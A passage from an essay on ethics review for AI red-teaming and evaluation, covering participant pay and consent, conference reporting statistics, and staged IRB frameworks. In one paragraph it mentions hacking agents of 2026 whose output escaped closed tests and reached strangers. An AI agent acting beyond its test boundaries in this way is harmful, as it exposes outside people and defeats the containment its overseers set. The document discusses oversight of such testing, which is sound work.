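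McKee's guidelines are for AI researchers who may never have run a study with human participants. McKee keeps the three Belmont principles, renaming respect for persons "autonomy", and adds accountability because companies have a commercial interest in the results, and far more money and legal help than their participants.

Several of the guidelines suit red-teaming. Researchers should explain what kind of AI system the work will help to build, since some people may not want to help. They should be careful about recruiting colleagues, who may not feel free to refuse. They should pay by the hour, preferably a living wage, and pay for the time worked if someone stops early. They should avoid paying so much for risky work that people ignore their own interests.

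The advice on pay is hard to follow for unpleasant work. Someone whose job is to write racist abuse surely deserves more than someone who labels pictures of cats, but a higher rate makes the job harder for a poor person to refuse. Paying people even if they leave early helps, because they can earn something without finishing.

McKee's survey of AI conference papers found that about a quarter reported ethical review and 17.5 percent reported consent. Of the 838 relevant papers, 24.6 percent reported pay. McKee only spot-checked the language model's output, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

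The averages combine very different rates at the two conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI. At NeurIPS, 53.6 percent of the papers reported ethical review and 43.8 percent reported consent, compared with 9.9 and 2.6 percent at AAAI. NeurIPS added ethical questions to its author checklist in 2021, which may explain part of the gap. The conferences may also attract different kinds of study, and completing a checklist does not guarantee that a team treated its participants well. But if the checklist produced even half of the gap, it improved reporting with very little effort.

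Conferences can also refuse papers. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues report that NeurIPS sent 13 papers to ethics advisers in 2020. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their statements about the work's effects or removed problematic datasets. Review at this stage can protect people whose data the authors planned to publish, but it comes too late to protect a tester who has already spent weeks reading abusive text.

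McKee's guidelines apply to evaluations in which people take part. They would improve conditions for volunteers and paid red-teamers, but they do not cover tests that involve only a model and practice machines.

### Changing the existing boards

The Ada Lovelace Institute favors improving existing ethics committees over building new ones. It found that many rely on unpaid members with little training in AI. Their principles come from medicine, where a researcher usually meets the patient, and fit poorly when the researcher has only a dataset. The committees also tend to review a project once, before it starts, although some risks appear later.

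The institute recommends paying the members of review bodies, including people with experience of the harms in question, and writing a new set of principles, a "Belmont 2.0". It also recommends several reviews for high-risk projects, such as one when researchers collect data and another when they publish. Its recommendations are for AI research in general, but this one would suit evaluation particularly well. Most of the mistakes in the audits of ChatGPT and Grok occurred in publication, so a review at that stage could have caught them.

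A newer proposal covers evaluation directly. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, divide the development of an AI system into three stages, and the IRB reviews each one before it begins:

1. The system learns from existing data, and nobody uses its output.
2. People test the output, but nobody relies on it for real decisions.
3. The output influences real decisions, such as a patient's treatment or a student's course placement.

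Before any of these stages, the researchers state what the system is for, who will use it, in what setting and within what limits. In the second stage, a hospital testing a program that marks tumours on scans could compare the program's marks with doctors' marks, but would have to keep the results out of patients' records. Eto and colleagues include stress tests with adversarial inputs in the second stage, so red-teaming belongs there.

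The framework assumes that risk grows as a system gets closer to being used for real decisions. This is sensible for a medical program but less so for red-teaming, because testers may see the worst output in the second stage, before the developer has fixed anything. The hacking agents of 2026 were also supposed to be in closed tests, but their output reached strangers. For such tests, the statement of limits should cover the test as well as the finished system. It should name the machines an agent may attack and the person who will check that it can't reach any others. The framework is also written for human-subjects research, so it is of little use when a board has decided that a test involves no human subjects.

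Eto and colleagues report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted the framework. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls a three-stage framework of this kind an "emerging gold standard". But nobody has shown that it protects people better. Eto and colleagues criticise an earlier pilot at the US Department of Veterans Affairs for measuring how easy reviewers found the work rather than whether participants were safer. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to their evidence, which consists mostly of adoptions and grateful comments from people who attended their presentations.

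### The case against more review

The evidence that ethics boards reduce harm is surprisingly weak, given that the system is half a century old. Prunkl and colleagues describe a large and divided literature in which critics complain of bureaucracy and inconsistent decisions between boards. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a 2011 survey of such research, which found that some boards approved projects without conditions while others rejected similar ones outright. The literature seems too weak to support Hadley and colleagues' claim that IRBs "have been proven" to make research safer for participants. The favourable surveys that Prunkl and colleagues cite show mainly that people consider the boards useful and necessary.

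One reply is that the benefit of review is hard to measure, because prevented injuries can't be counted and serious injuries are rare in any case. Boards that disagree about ordinary studies could still stop the worst ones. Review may even work before anyone reads the application. An engineer told Bernstein and colleagues that the team wanted to avoid embarrassment in front of the panel, so it had spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology.

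These replies make it plausible that review helps, but not that its benefits outweigh its burdens. A large AI developer could learn more by randomly assigning some of its low-risk evaluations to a fuller review, then comparing the two groups on testers' distress, privacy complaints and delays. The study would probably miss the rarest harms, but it would show whether review improves everyday practice.

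Delay is the most practical objection to ethics review. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that some researchers have abandoned projects because ethics review took too long. AI developers change their models often, and an auditor may be trying to document ongoing harm, as with Grok. Gupta and colleagues compare ethics review with a 1970 American law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their plans. Agencies don't have to choose the least harmful plan, critics say agencies abuse exemptions, and the studies can delay clean-energy projects. A badly designed review of AI tests could similarly cause delay without preventing much harm.

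A board could approve a general plan instead of reviewing every test. The plan would limit testers' hours, the data the team keeps and the systems an agent can reach. The developer could then run the tests as often as it liked and return to the board only if it wanted to exceed a limit. Britain's scheme for illegal images would likewise authorise testers rather than each test.

A committee set up to protect testers might also go beyond that purpose and judge whether the findings are welcome. Some of the Stanford engineers feared that panels would judge proposals on social value as well as scientific merit, or would block needed research on dangers. Red-teaming aims to produce harmful output, so a nervous committee could always find a reason to object to it.

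The best protection is a short list of harms that the committee may consider. The list should include harm to testers, people in the data and bystanders, and misuse of attacks that the team publishes. Embarrassment to a company or government should not be on it, and the committee should have to explain any refusal in writing. Researchers may accept a committee's power to refuse projects more readily than expected. Eleven of the 16 grant holders interviewed at Stanford thought the panel should be able to reject an especially troubling project, though five of them stressed that it should first try to help the researchers fix it.

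Review boards' lack of technical knowledge is harder to fix. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that committees often understand neither AI methods nor the field where researchers want to use them. A board can bring in specialists, as the organisers of the laboratory trial with novices did, but the field is small, and many specialists work for AI developers or depend on their funding. Stanford's practice of pairing a reviewer from the field with one from outside is a reasonable compromise. For a test of hacking agents, the board should also pay an independent engineer to check the network.

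Prunkl and colleagues warn that statements about the effects of research can create a false sense of security. Committee approval can do the same, as can a decision like Princeton's that a study involves no human subjects. A board that approves an AI evaluation should therefore list in its approval letter the risks it did not examine and name the person responsible for each.
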